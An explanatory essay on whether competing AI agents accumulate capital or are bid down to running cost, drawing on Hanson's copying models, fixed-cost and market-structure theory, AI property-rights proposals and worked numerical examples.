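# Will competing AI agents accumulate capital or be bid down to subsistence?

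## What the question asks and the economics it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps and can buy, sell or work with little supervision. Unlike a human worker, an agent is software, so whoever holds its trained model can run as many copies (separate running instances) as the available computers allow. *AI and the Economy* (2026) places such systems between capital and labor, the two usual factors of production, because people own and accumulate them like capital, but the systems do the work of labor.

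Suppose an agent sells an hour of bookkeeping for $6. Its operator pays 80 cents to rent computer chips and 20 cents for electricity, which leaves $5. If anyone can start a thousand identical copies of the agent, a rival might do so and offer the same hour for $5. Someone else with a thousand copies might then offer it for $3.

On one view, the price falls to $1, where each copy earns only what it costs to run. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued this about software minds. The opposing view is that some sellers pull ahead and stay ahead. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) outlines how this could happen. Agents generate training data as they work, and the firm that runs them uses the data to improve them and can copy every improvement to all its agents at once. If its costs fall as it grows, newcomers cannot match its price, and the leading agents or their owners grow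 rich.

In this disagreement, people conflate three things that can change independently: what an agent earns for its work, what it earns on any capital it owns, and who receives the money. An agent's work may pay no more than its costs while the owner of its chips makes a large profit.

### Costs, profit and rent

The $1 in the example is the agent's running cost, the cost of keeping one copy working. An agent whose earnings just cover this cost is at subsistence and has nothing left to save. If chips become more expensive, the subsistence level rises because a copy must earn more to keep working.

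Running cost excludes the cost of training the model. Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once, however many hours the agent later works. The marginal cost is the cost of one more hour, here $1. Suppose training cost $100 million. Spread over 100 million hours of work, it adds $1 to each hour, for an average cost of $2. Over a billion hours, it adds 10 cents, for an average of $1.10. This fall in average cost as output grows is called an economy of scale, and it favors whoever sells the most. At a price of $1, as in the example of the thousand copies, nobody ever repays the $100 million. The rivals must therefore either have got the model for nothing, perhaps because its developer published it, or pay the developer to use it, in which case their costs exceed $1.

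Free entry means that anyone who sees a profit can start competing for it. eCampusOntario's *How Entry and Exit Lead to Zero Profits in the Long Run* gives the textbook account, in which profits draw firms in and losses drive them out. While the bookkeeping hour sells for $3, operators make money, so more of them start copies and the price falls. If it falls too far, to 80 cents, they lose money on every hour and switch copies off until the price recovers. Human firms take months or years to adjust because they have to hire staff and build premises. An operator with spare chips could adjust far faster, which is one reason to expect the zero-profit result to hold more closely for agents than for people. But the result requires free entry at every stage, and a market that is open to new operators can be nearly closed to new developers.

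Entry stops when economic profit reaches zero, but owners can still earn money at that point. Economic profit is what remains after all costs, including what the owner's money could have earned elsewhere. Pearson gives the example of owners who put their own capital into a business and so give up the interest on it. Suppose an operator buys $10,000 worth of chips. Over a year, the operator takes in $4,000, spends $1,500 on electricity and upkeep, and sees the chips lose $2,000 of their value. An accountant would report a profit of $500. The same $10,000 in bonds at 5 percent would also have brought in $500, so the economic profit is zero, even though the operator has $500 to save.

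That $500 is the normal return on capital. A copy that hires its chips pays this return to their owner as part of the hire price and keeps nothing. If the agent owned the chips, it would receive the $500 itself, even though its work paid no better than anyone else's. Competition can therefore push economic profit to zero while some participants steadily accumulate wealth. Both views could be right about the same market, one about wages and the other about capital.

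AnalystNotes' *Types of Profit Measures* defines economic rent as income above the amount that induces an owner to offer a resource. If a chip's next best use would earn its owner 30 cents an hour, and operators of agents bid 80 cents, the rent is 50 cents an hour. It lasts as long as chips are scarce. Entry can compete it away too, but only as fast as manufacturers build more chips, which is much slower than copying software.

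Concentration, the share of a market that its largest sellers hold, is often high where there are economies of scale, and Hadfield and Koh expect it to be high where agents bring falling marginal costs. High concentration does not by itself imply high profit, because even two giant sellers of bookkeeping may undercut each other until their prices fall to cost.

### Who receives the money

An hour of the agent's work can benefit the agent itself, the operator who runs it, the developer of the model, the owner of the chips, and the customer. Which of them gains depends mostly on what is scarce.

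Suppose the hour of bookkeeping is worth $10 to the customer. If the model is free and chips are plentiful, the price falls to $1, which covers only chips and electricity, and the customer is $9 better off. No one records that gain as income, so it is easy to overlook. If the developer instead keeps the model private and charges $5 an hour for it, the price is $6. The operator breaks even, and the developer gets $5, out of which it has to repay the cost of training. If the model is free but chips are short, operators bid against one another until an hour of chip time costs, say, $5.80. With electricity, the price is again $6, but the extra $5 goes to the chip owner instead of the developer. Operators make a profit only if they hold an asset that newcomers cannot copy, such as a client's trust or ten years of a client's records.

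The agent does the same work in each of these cases and receives none of the surplus. One company may fill several of the roles, as a developer does when it owns chips and sells its agents' work directly. Its accounts will then not show which role earned the money.

### Agents as property and agents as owners

The agent keeps nothing for a legal reason as well as an economic one. People or firms own today's AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI therefore cannot make an enforceable contract, its owner may take whatever it earns, and an owner who promises it a share may break the promise at will. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, sees little difficulty for now, because owners generally come forward to take the profits. The harder case, which Fagan takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, is an agent that starts other agents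 without being told to. Cowen suggested that nobody owns these new agents. An unowned agent could collect payments, pay its own server fees and invest in new abilities, and if it escaped tax it could undercut taxpaying competitors. Fagan would rather give it an owner. It would go to the parent agent's owner if someone can trace it to a parent, and otherwise generally to whoever first takes custody of it.

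Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, would let future AIs that match human abilities make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Their main purpose is to reduce the danger of violent conflict between humans and AIs, but these rights would also let an AI accumulate resources. It could trade its work for an hour of chip time, keep it, and trade again. It could also hire people. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI is not short of time in the way a person is, because copies can work in parallel, but every copy needs hardware and power. An AI that is short of chips may gain by paying humans for work that would otherwise use up chip time. If it is short of energy, that advantage disappears, because humans need energy too.

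They would not grant these AIs a right to reproduce, on safety grounds, since unsupervised copying could soon leave AIs outnumbering people many times over. But a limit on copying also limits the entry of new AI workers. If it bound owners and developers as well as the AIs themselves, it would tend to keep wages above the cost of running an AI.

If AIs keep their own wages, developers need another reason to pay for training them. In *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short essay from Windfall Trust, Goldstein and Salib suggest that developers could receive a share of their AIs' earnings. They accept that humans would give up part of current output, but expect faster growth to make up for it. They correctly note that if AIs consumed half of all resources, people would still come out ahead once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. Whether growth would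 be that much faster is contested. The essay relies on the historical record of human serfdom and slavery to support the claim, and that record may not carry over to software.

Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes a related proposal in *The case for AI property rights*. It drops the assumption that AIs will want any human labor; people could live entirely off what they own. Assadi says in an AXRP podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that the rights would make no sense for current systems and should wait for AIs with goals that persist from one setting to another. Those AIs could refuse work, earn wages, and hold shares, land or bonds, and obsolete ones would keep their savings. Developers would recover their costs by training AIs that willingly hand wages back, or by holding part of the equity in each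 AI.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the scheme might be a disguised pause on AI development, because few companies would pay for training if the AI kept the proceeds. Assadi partly agreed, calling it a pause that takes effect only if developers cannot build AIs that choose to pay them back. The subsistence view raises a further difficulty. Assadi thinks training a model costs roughly as much as running it over its lifetime, so an AI would have to earn about twice its running cost to cover both. If competition among copies pushes wages down to running cost, an AI with a right to its wages would still have nothing left to repay its developer or to pay out on the developer's equity.

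### What counts as one agent

Any claim about how much "each agent" earns requires a way to count agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. They propose counting legal entities instead of programs. Humans would own each entity, called an "A-corp", and AIs would run it. The A-corp would hold money, contracts and computing power in its own name. A-corps that let careless or disloyal copies near the assets would run out of funds and close, so the survivors should behave like single agents with steady goals. Wealth could accumulate in an A-corp under an AI's management while still belonging to human shareholders, an arrangement between today's law and the two proposals above.

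How much hangs on the counting rule is clear from a simulation by Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*. Sixteen providers had a skill at planning routes, and the simulation made one exact copy of each provider's planner. Eight customers posted 64 tasks, with the payment for each set aside in advance, and the tasks competed for four slots of computing time. Gurney and Morstatter then ran the same scenario under three sets of rules:

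| How the rules treat the copy | Who owns the copied skill | Who is paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent supplier | The copy | The copy, for the tasks it performs | 40 |
| Licensed capacity | The original provider | The original provider | 24, plus 64 temporary workers without accounts |
| A successor to the original | The successor, which also inherits the provider's standing commitment but not its balance | Whichever member of the lineage performs the task | 40 |

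All 64 tasks succeeded every time, with the same routes and completion times. Only ownership, duties and payments differed. With one credit reserved per task, average income per supplier is two credits under the first set of rules and four under the second. Redrafting a license could therefore double or halve a statistic on earnings per agent without changing the work.

Gurney and Morstatter state that the simulation has no bearing on incentives or equilibrium. Nobody in it set a price, left the market or chose whether to copy, and no task failed, so the rules about shared duties were never tested. The simulation shows that the three arrangements are coherent enough to run, but not which of them competing owners would choose.

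### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Economic theory can identify the conditions each view depends on, such as free access to models, the size of fixed costs and the freedom to save, but not which of them will hold. The sizes of existing firms are a guide to whether early leads tend to grow or fade. Since a big firm need not be profitable, records of how long unusual profits last are a better test of lasting advantage. Markets where machines already trade against each other can show whether speed and imitation erode profits or whether the fastest machine keeps them. The prices and accounts of companies that sell AI models could show how much the developer, the operator, the chip owner and the customer each receive now. Experiments that give agents money and let them trade are the most direct evidence on the agents themselves. They can show whether current agents can make a gain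 and keep it, but not what millions of copies would earn after years of free entry.

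## Why free copying pushes earnings down to running costs

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence wherever population can grow faster than output. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explains why this held for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. Farmland was scarce, so each extra worker added less food than the last, and technology improved too slowly to compensate. When families earned more than they needed, they raised more children, whose labor pushed pay back down.

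Wages later rose far above subsistence. Hanson, quoted on the economics site Econlib (2009), argues that this happened because economies grew faster than they could add well-trained people. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a copy of a trained worker could start at once. Hanson therefore expects copying to return wages to the subsistence level Malthus described.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) works out the mechanism for uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains. Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer does not much care whether she has copies, and an investor offers to lend a new copy the price of its hardware. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan from its wages and still have a life worth living. Each new copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers the wage a little, and the offers continue until the wage reaches the lowest level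 she would accept for a copy. A few willing uploads are enough to set the wage even if other lawyers refuse to be copied, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up being copies of one person.

The argument is simpler for an AI agent because nobody needs the agent's consent. Whoever holds the model decides how many copies to run, and the lowest wage they will accept is the running cost.

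### A market with 9,000 copies

Suppose an hour of agent work is worth $10 minus $0.001 for each copy at work, and a copy costs $1 an hour to run. The value falls as copies multiply because customers fill their most urgent needs first. With 2,000 copies, the price is $8 and each copy makes its operator a profit of $7 an hour. Other people see this profit and start their own copies. At 6,000 copies the price is down to $4, but another copy would still make a profit. Copying stops at 9,000, where the price equals the $1 running cost and one more copy would lose money.

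Now suppose there are only enough chips to run 4,000 copies. An hour of a copy's work sells for $6. As in the earlier bookkeeping example, operators bid chip rent up from 80 cents to $5.80 an hour. With 20 cents for electricity, a copy now costs the full $6 it earns, and the extra $5 goes to the chip owners.

| | Copies | Price of an hour | Extra income of chip owners, per hour | Profit of model owner, per hour | Gain to customers, per hour |
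|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free model, plenty of chips | 9,000 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 | $40,500 |
| Free model, chips for 4,000 copies | 4,000 | $6.00 | $20,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| One owner controls every copy, plenty of chips | 4,500 | $5.50 | $0 | $20,250 | $10,125 |

In the last row, a single owner runs the number of copies that maximizes profit before training costs. The owner stops at 4,500 because another copy would lower the price of every copy's work, and the owner would lose more on the existing copies than the new one earned. The copies keep nothing in any of the three cases.

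### Hanson's growth model

The example takes the $1 running cost as given. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, sets out a model of a whole economy in which that cost falls over time and pulls wages down with it. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Hanson makes one change to a standard growth model: labor is the sum of human workers and machine workers, and one can replace the other. A machine worker costs the same to build as an ordinary computer, and that price, P, falls steadily.

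An investor buys a computer only if its earnings cover both the interest on the money and the computer's loss of value as newer ones get cheaper. The required yearly earnings are therefore price × (interest rate + rate at which the price falls). If interest is 5 percent and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year, a $10,000 computer has to earn about $4,000 a year.

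While labor earns less than $4,000, nobody builds machine workers. Computers only help humans do their jobs, and human wages rise as the economy grows. Once wages would rise above that, investors build machine workers until the wage is back at $4,000. Two years later the same computer costs $5,000, so investors build more until the wage is about $2,000. After that, wages fall as fast as computer prices do, if interest rates hold steady. Human wages fall too, because in this model the two kinds of worker are interchangeable.

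Meanwhile, with values that Hanson calls conservative (α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02), economic growth jumps from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. Total wages remain a quarter of output, so they also grow at 45 percent a year. Since each worker's pay halves every two years, the number of machine workers must grow at about 80 percent a year. The income from any one machine would shrink, but an owner who kept a constant share of all the machines would see their income grow as fast as the economy. Hanson makes this point about humans, whose income per person could rise rapidly if they kept a fixed fraction of capital.

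The wage is the same whether the machines are property or borrow the money for their own hardware and pay it back. Hanson later told io9, in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence. The forum post *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* argues that if humans own all the capital, an AI that obeys an owner is as useful to them as one that sells its services in perfect competition.

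### Subsistence is a moving target

How fast the floor drops depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers what happens if the cost of a given amount of computing falls fourfold each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. In the market above, one year of this decline would cut the running cost from $1 to 25 cents. Operators would then start another 750 copies, which would push the price down to 25 cents and leave each copy with no more left over than before.

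The same source also mentions that more advanced AIs may need much more computing, which would push running costs up. The cost of doing today's work could then fall sharply while the cost of running the best available agent stayed the same or rose. An agent's subsistence level therefore depends on which model it runs as well as on the price of chips.

In both Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) and Hanson's model, an agent's work sells for the cost of the hardware that runs it, but the two models differ on what happens to the hardware's earnings. In Restrepo's model, AI can eventually do every kind of work that growth depends on. The wage for work that AI also does then settles at the value of the computing needed to replicate it. Computing does not become cheap relative to output, because nothing else limits production and each extra unit of computing adds as much as the last. Nearly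 all income ends up with the owners of computing power. In Hanson's model, each extra computer adds less than the one before, so what a single computer earns keeps falling.

### Copied human minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies the argument to a society of "ems", short for brain emulations, a later name for uploads. Hanson expects that once 1,000 humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. This prediction is looser than the $1 in the example, since it would also allow a wage of $3.

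The formula Hanson gave io9 partly explains why wages could stay above running costs. The wage for a type of job covers the hardware, each copy's share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that job. Each copy's share of the training cost shrinks as the number of trained copies grows. The extra payment could last in small, specialized jobs, where there may be too little demand to attract a second seller.

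Copying also removes most of the premium for talent. In a passage of the book quoted on Econlib, Hanson points out that employers today hire fewer lawyers than they otherwise would because lawyers cost more than janitors. If the best lawyer can be copied as easily as anyone else, lawyers are no longer scarce. This applies only partly to AI agents. Hanson's ems all need similar hardware at a given speed, but a large AI model costs more to run than a small one, so a better agent may have to charge more to break even.

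### When the assumptions fail

The market settles at 9,000 copies and $1 only if copies are identical, nobody has a secret skill, entry is free, the supply of chips grows with demand, and sellers do not collude.

A seller whose copies are better than the rest can keep the extra earnings. In *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how large this advantage might be for ems. The most productive of 10 billion people at a given task would be a little over 3 percent more productive than the second best and 5 percent more productive than the third. The best group of copies could use its 3 percent advantage to take about 20 extra minutes of leisure in a ten-hour working day. In the example, a seller whose copies do 3 percent more work per hour could serve the whole market at $1 and make about $260 an hour in total, or about 3 cents per copy. Hanson's percentages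 come from the spread of human ability, so they don't predict the gap between two AI models, which depends on what developers spend and how quickly others imitate them. Reputation can also give an agent an advantage over otherwise equal rivals. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) warns that one agent with a large enough lead could monopolize a market, because its copies can take many jobs at once.

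A secret skill is worth much more than a small advantage over rivals. If only one developer knows how to build an agent that can do the work, the last row of the table applies, and the developer makes $20,250 an hour until a rival discovers the method or somebody leaks the model.

Governments can restrict entry even when everyone has the technology. A legal limit of 4,000 copies would raise the price to $6, the same as a chip shortage, but the extra $5 would go to whoever held the permits. Hanson doubts that such limits would last, because employers could evade a minimum wage with hidden copies, and controlling the number of copies would take strong global coordination and surveillance. That doubt is reasonable for software that fits on a few machines, but less so for agents that need large data centers, which are hard to hide.

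A fixed supply of chips does not guarantee that their owners can keep collecting the extra $5. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) simulates two cases. In the first, the stock of computing power is fixed, but technology keeps improving what it can do while demand stays the same. The income from owning it falls from 64 units to almost zero. In the second, computing sets a hard limit on output, and customers always want more than the limit allows. The income rises from 446 to 607. If better software let the chips in the example run 12,000 copies instead of 4,000, they could do more work than customers would take even for free, and the $5 would disappear.

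### Copies that hold out for more pay

Suppose the 9,000 copies, or their operators, agreed to cut their number to 4,500 and charge $5.50 an hour. Each remaining copy would earn $4.50 an hour above its running cost, but that margin also gives sellers a reason to break the agreement. Someone who starts 1,000 extra copies pushes the price down to $4.50 and makes $3,500 an hour from them. The other sellers together earn $4,500 an hour less, and their best response is to start more copies too.

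Hanson recognized the problem in 1994, adding in a footnote to his argument about the lawyer that there must be enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. *The Age of Em* puts more weight on clans, Hanson's term for all the copies of one human, which would negotiate pay together. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that one dissenter is enough to destroy a clan's margin, because a copy that faces deletion will take any wage that keeps it running, and its own copies will then fill the market. Hanson replied that the clan pays for training and marketing in return for a contractual share of each member's wages, so no member may accept a job at bare subsistence, and that clans without such contracts go bankrupt. The commenter answered that contracts do not enforce themselves, and that a copy about to be deleted has little to lose by breaking one.

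Hanson's reply explains why pay would cover training as well as hardware, but not why it would be any higher, since rival clans with the same costs could still undercut each other. Even an agreement between the leading clans would help them only a little, because the productivity of the best outsider limits what they can gain. Hanson estimates that if the two best clans cooperated fully against the third, one clan's extra leisure would rise from 20 to 30 minutes a day and the other's from zero to 10.

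Defection by individual copies is a smaller problem with today's AI agents, because the operator sets the price and the developer can restrict the operator by license. The dissenter the commenter describes would more likely be a rival developer, or anyone with a published or stolen copy of the model.

### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan found much of *The Age of Em* unconvincing and listed ten criticisms on Econlib. Several concern consciousness or the treatment of ems and do not affect the wage argument, but one strengthens it. Caplan asks why employers would not copy the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Such workers would be the least likely to hold out for higher pay. AI developers can go further by training their agents' dispositions directly.

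Caplan's main economic objection is to the speed of growth. Hanson assumes that an em economy would double every month, and Caplan answers that zoning, natural resources and suitable locations would slow growth long before it reached that rate. Hanson replied on Econlib in 2016 that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that societies eventually overcame those obstacles. Caplan responded that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles. Caplan's argument is more convincing, but copying can push wages down to running costs without monthly doubling. If a bottleneck kept the number of copies at 4,000 for twenty years, chip owners would get rich during that time while the copies earned nothing beyond their running costs.

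A reader of that exchange, Bill Woolsey, asked why anyone would want so many copies. Malthus relied on the human urge to have children, and software has no such urge. In Hanson's model, investors copy workers for profit, so they stop when profit runs out, which in the example is at 9,000 copies, however many more the planet could house. *Malthusian Competition* compares the copies to pets. Dogs evolved to fill a niche, and breeders also supply them to meet demand. Woolsey is right that customers' demand, not the urge to reproduce, limits the population, but the last copy still earns only its running cost.

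Caplan and Hanson largely agree on the final distribution of income. Econlib's *What the Future Holds* sums up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who was optimistic about population growth. Wages fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but humans also own land, capital and the machines themselves, and the slogan holds only as long as the machines own nothing.

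### Land, energy and other things nobody can copy

Building chip factories can eventually end a chip shortage, but investment cannot create land, and Barnett bases the long-run case for subsistence on this limit. If labor, capital and land all doubled, output would double too. If only labor and capital doubled, output would less than double, and each worker would produce less than before.

The effect is gradual. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.1 in a production formula like Hanson's, with labor and other capital sharing the remaining 0.9. If workers and equipment both double ten times, about a thousandfold increase, output rises 512-fold and output per worker falls by half. Landowners, who receive a fixed tenth of output, earn 512 times as much. Barnett accepts that better technology could outweigh this for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000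 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When technology stops improving, wages fall to the energy cost of running an AI.

The economist Philip Trammell, in a post on full automation and wages, shows how much of this depends on land and other natural resources. He points out that if a robot can do a job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, it drags the wage down to the price of a kilowatt-hour in one occupation taken alone, because more workers there lower the price of what they make. People often reason that this must always happen, but it need not happen across the whole economy. If nothing is fixed in supply, the robots and their equipment can grow together, and each robot keeps producing as much as before. A kilowatt-hour can then yield a great deal of valuable output, so the owner of the power plant can charge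 a great deal for it.

The worked example has the same limit, because it describes a single kind of work. Across the whole economy, the price of work could fall to the running cost, or the running cost could rise to meet the price. Either way, an agent that rents its hardware has nothing left. But if the running cost rises, the suppliers of chips and electricity gain what customers would otherwise have saved through lower prices. Trammell adds that only a small share of output goes to natural resources today, so the drag from land should be weak until the economy is far larger. Barnett is writing about that much larger economy, so the two analyses are compatible.

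Song shows that cheaper agents raise land rents only if the total spent on producing the agents' work falls, which frees money to bid for land. In the example, a drop in running cost from $8 to $6 would double the number of copies to 4,000 and raise spending from $16,000 to $24,000 an hour, leaving less for land. A drop from $1 to 50 cents would cut spending from $9,000 to $4,750 an hour, and landowners could expect to receive some of the $4,250 saved.

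The scarce input may also be human. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) forecasts that as the price of routine work falls toward the cost of computing, the surplus will go to people who can check the results and to firms that insure customers against mistakes. If an accountant had to sign off on every hour of the agent's bookkeeping, and accountants could sign off on only 4,000 hours, they could charge what the chip owners charged before.

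### What a model of this kind can show

Models of free copying give an investigator specific causes to check for when an agent's work sells for more than it costs. If agents earn $6 an hour while chips rent for 80 cents, either somebody must be keeping others from getting a skill, a permit or a share of the market, or not enough competitors have entered yet.

The models cannot show how long the adjustment takes. Hanson assumes that machines can be built instantly, but chip factories need time to produce them. Song's figures come from simulations with invented values, and the demand for agent work in the example is also invented. The models assume free entry, so they cannot show that entry will be free. They predict prices but not ownership, so the wage could be $1 whether the machines have a few owners or millions.

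## How fixed costs and scale can protect a leading agent

In the bookkeeping example, a price of $1 an hour never repaid the cost of training. A developer who expects a price that low has no reason to train a model, so the cost of training may keep rivals out.

Suppose training a model costs $100 million and each task costs $1 to run. Over the model's useful life of one year, customers want 50 million tasks and will pay up to $6 for each. A single seller needs $2 per task to recover the training cost, so it breaks even at a price of $3. If two developers each train a model and split the market evenly, each must recover its training cost from only 25 million tasks, so it breaks even at $5.

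With demand for a billion tasks, one seller would need to charge only $1.10 per task to cover its costs, and two would need to charge $1.20. Customers might gladly pay the extra 10 cents to have a choice of supplier. So a training bill protects a leader only if it is large relative to the market, and $100 million may deter competitors in one kind of work but hardly matter in another.

### What happens when a second seller arrives

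Two sellers of identical models could both survive at $5, but that price would not last. Whoever drops to $4.90 takes all 50 million tasks. The other then has to go lower, and each has a reason to keep cutting until the price reaches $1, because the training money is gone whether or not they sell anything. At $1, each has lost the full $100 million it spent on training. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of price war in 1883.

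A developer who expects this will not train a second model. The leader can then charge $6 and make $150 million after paying for training. The high price does not attract a newcomer, because the price would fall to $1 once it entered. When identical sellers compete on price, we should therefore expect few sellers, with high profits if there is only one and heavy losses if there are two. The leader is safer when a newcomer would face fiercer price competition.

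A shortage of chips can prevent the price war. If each of two sellers has chips for only 20 million tasks, they cannot serve the whole market, and neither gains by cutting its price below $6. Each makes $5 per task on 20 million tasks, which exactly covers its training cost. Sellers can also keep some margin on their own customers if their models differ, for example if one is better at tax returns and the other at payroll.

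A developer can also recover the cost of training by selling something else. A chip maker might train a model and publish it for free, because every copy needs chips to run. Operators would then compete until the price of a task fell to the cost of running the model, and customers would pay for training through the price of chips.

### When the threat of entry is enough

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982) that even a lone seller may be unable to charge a monopoly price. This happens when a newcomer can match the leader's costs, sell before the leader changes its price, and leave without losing what it invested. If the leader charges $6, a newcomer can charge $5.90, take the market for a while and leave. The leader can prevent this only by charging $3, which just covers its costs. Under these conditions,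 the theory predicts that a market can have few sellers without high profits.

Its conditions fit operators much better than developers. An operator who rents chips by the hour and licenses a model can enter the market and leave within a week at almost no loss. A developer who has spent $100 million on training has what economists call a sunk cost, because the only way to recover the money is to sell the model, and buyers won't pay much for it after a price war. The leader also has plenty of time to respond to a new developer, since training a model takes months and the leader can change its price in seconds.

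Competition can still lower prices if it happens before anyone pays to train a model. In a 1968 article on utilities, the economist Harold Demsetz proposed that customers jointly invite suppliers to bid for the right to serve them all. In the example, developers would bid the price down to $3, and only the winner would train a model. A government or a group of banks could organize such an auction, but millions of small customers probably could not. The contract would also have to specify the quality of a model that did not exist yet.

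### When the training bill grows with the market

John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that how market size affects the number of sellers depends on whether they can win customers by spending more on quality.

In a standard model of mild competition, developers choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. If customers' total spending stays the same at any price, each of N identical developers earns that spending divided by N², before paying for training. Developers keep entering until these earnings just cover the cost of training.

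| Customers' total spending | Sellers if training costs $100 million | Sellers if training costs a quarter of customers' spending |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 2 | 2 |
| $10 billion | 10 | 2 |
| $1 trillion | 100 | 2 |

The last column simplifies Sutton's argument, in which sellers choose how much to spend. In a bigger market, a better model wins more extra sales, so it pays to spend more on training. A developer that keeps spending $100 million loses its customers to those that spend billions. Training budgets therefore grow with the market, but the number of sellers doesn't.

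For this to happen, customers must be willing to pay for better work, and the improvement must come mostly from fixed spending rather than higher running costs. Bookkeeping may not meet these conditions for long, because once an agent gets every entry right, customers have no further improvement to pay for, and the market moves toward the middle column. Drug design has no obvious limit of this kind. Specialists can also survive if a better drug-design agent does not attract customers who want legal research.

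Sutton's theory predicts that a market where spending escalates will have few sellers, but it doesn't predict that they will make high economic profits. In the $1 trillion market, each of the two sellers earns $250 billion above its running costs, which just covers the $250 billion it spent on training. Both would look very profitable to anyone who compared only prices with running costs.

### Can an easily copied idea earn a return?

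The economist Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) starts from the fact that any number of people can use a design without using it up. Competition would push the price of using a design down to marginal cost, leaving nothing to pay its inventor, so Romer's model gives each inventor a lasting patent that allows a higher price. Anyone can enter research, and people do so until the future profits from a patent are worth no more than the cost of discovery. In the model, each design therefore has a single seller who charges a high markup but makes no economic profit after paying for research.

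In *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2008), Michele Boldrin and David Levine dispute that inventors need a monopoly. They argue that people can use an idea only through a copy of it, such as a book, a machine or a trained worker, and that copies are scarce at first. Whoever buys an early copy can make and sell more, so the buyer will also pay for that future income. If the payment exceeds the cost of the discovery, the inventor has been repaid without a monopoly. Faster copying need not reduce the payment if sales rise proportionally more than prices fall. Boldrin and Levine accept that some worthwhile ideas cost too much for their inventors to be repaid this way. They predict that the first seller will earn a temporary rent and that there will eventually be many sellers.

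A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it in minutes, so any income from scarcity soon goes to chip owners instead. A developer who sells the file to buyers who are free to resell it cannot expect to earn much.

Keeping the file private changes this, because rivals then have to build their own model. If the developer in the example can charge $6 until they succeed, it makes about $21 million a month above running costs and recovers its $100 million in just under five months. It doesn't need a patent if rivals take at least that long. But the delay may be short. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic quickly copied Deep Research, a Google agent that searches the web and writes reports. Those two companies already had large models, so a newcomer would probably have taken longer.

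Romer's worry is therefore justified for a model that leaks or that its developer publishes. It is justified for a private model only if competitors imitate the model before the developer recovers its costs.

### Why a firm of copies might grow without limit

Training is not the only possible source of economies of scale. Copies might also produce more each when they work in larger groups. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, model this by separating two abilities. Competence is how well an agent does its tasks, and coordination is how well it works with others. In their main example, a firm with m members produces, per member,

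competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where c is the average coordination of the members. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term combines what members gain from each other's work with the attention they lose to dealing with one another. When c is below 1, the loss is greater, and it keeps growing with the firm.

Adding a member raises the logarithm of output per member by 1.75/(1+m)² through division of labor and lowers it by (1−c)/(1+m) through friction. Setting the two equal gives the best firm size:

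m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

Competence does not appear in this formula. If agents became ten times better at their tasks, each firm would produce ten times as much with the same number of members. Better coordination does change the size. The formula also gives the disadvantage of a rival that is half as big as the best size:

| Coordination, c | Best firm size | Output per copy at that size, if competence is 1 | Shortfall per copy at half that size |
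|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 | 4.6% |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.94 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 | 0.3% |

Up to this point, better coordination makes firms larger but does not protect them. At c = 0.97, a newcomer with 29 copies gets almost as much out of each copy as a leader with 57. As the market grows, more firms of about the best size enter, and each firm's share shrinks toward zero.

Once c passes 1, output per copy keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size, and one big firm can always produce more cheaply than two smaller ones. Imas and colleagues prove that as the market becomes very large, almost all output moves to firms about as big as the market itself, even if the advantage of size is slight. A large firm gets 1.4 percent less from each copy than a firm twice its size at c = 1.02, and 13 percent less at c = 1.2. Competition in the model is so strict that the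 smaller firm cannot survive even the 1.4 percent gap.

Demand limits the process. In the paper's small market, customers will not buy more than 200 units at any price, so a firm cannot grow large enough to use the advantage fully, and firms that employ humans survive. The giant firm may later need fewer copies, because if coordination keeps improving, output per copy eventually grows faster than sales.

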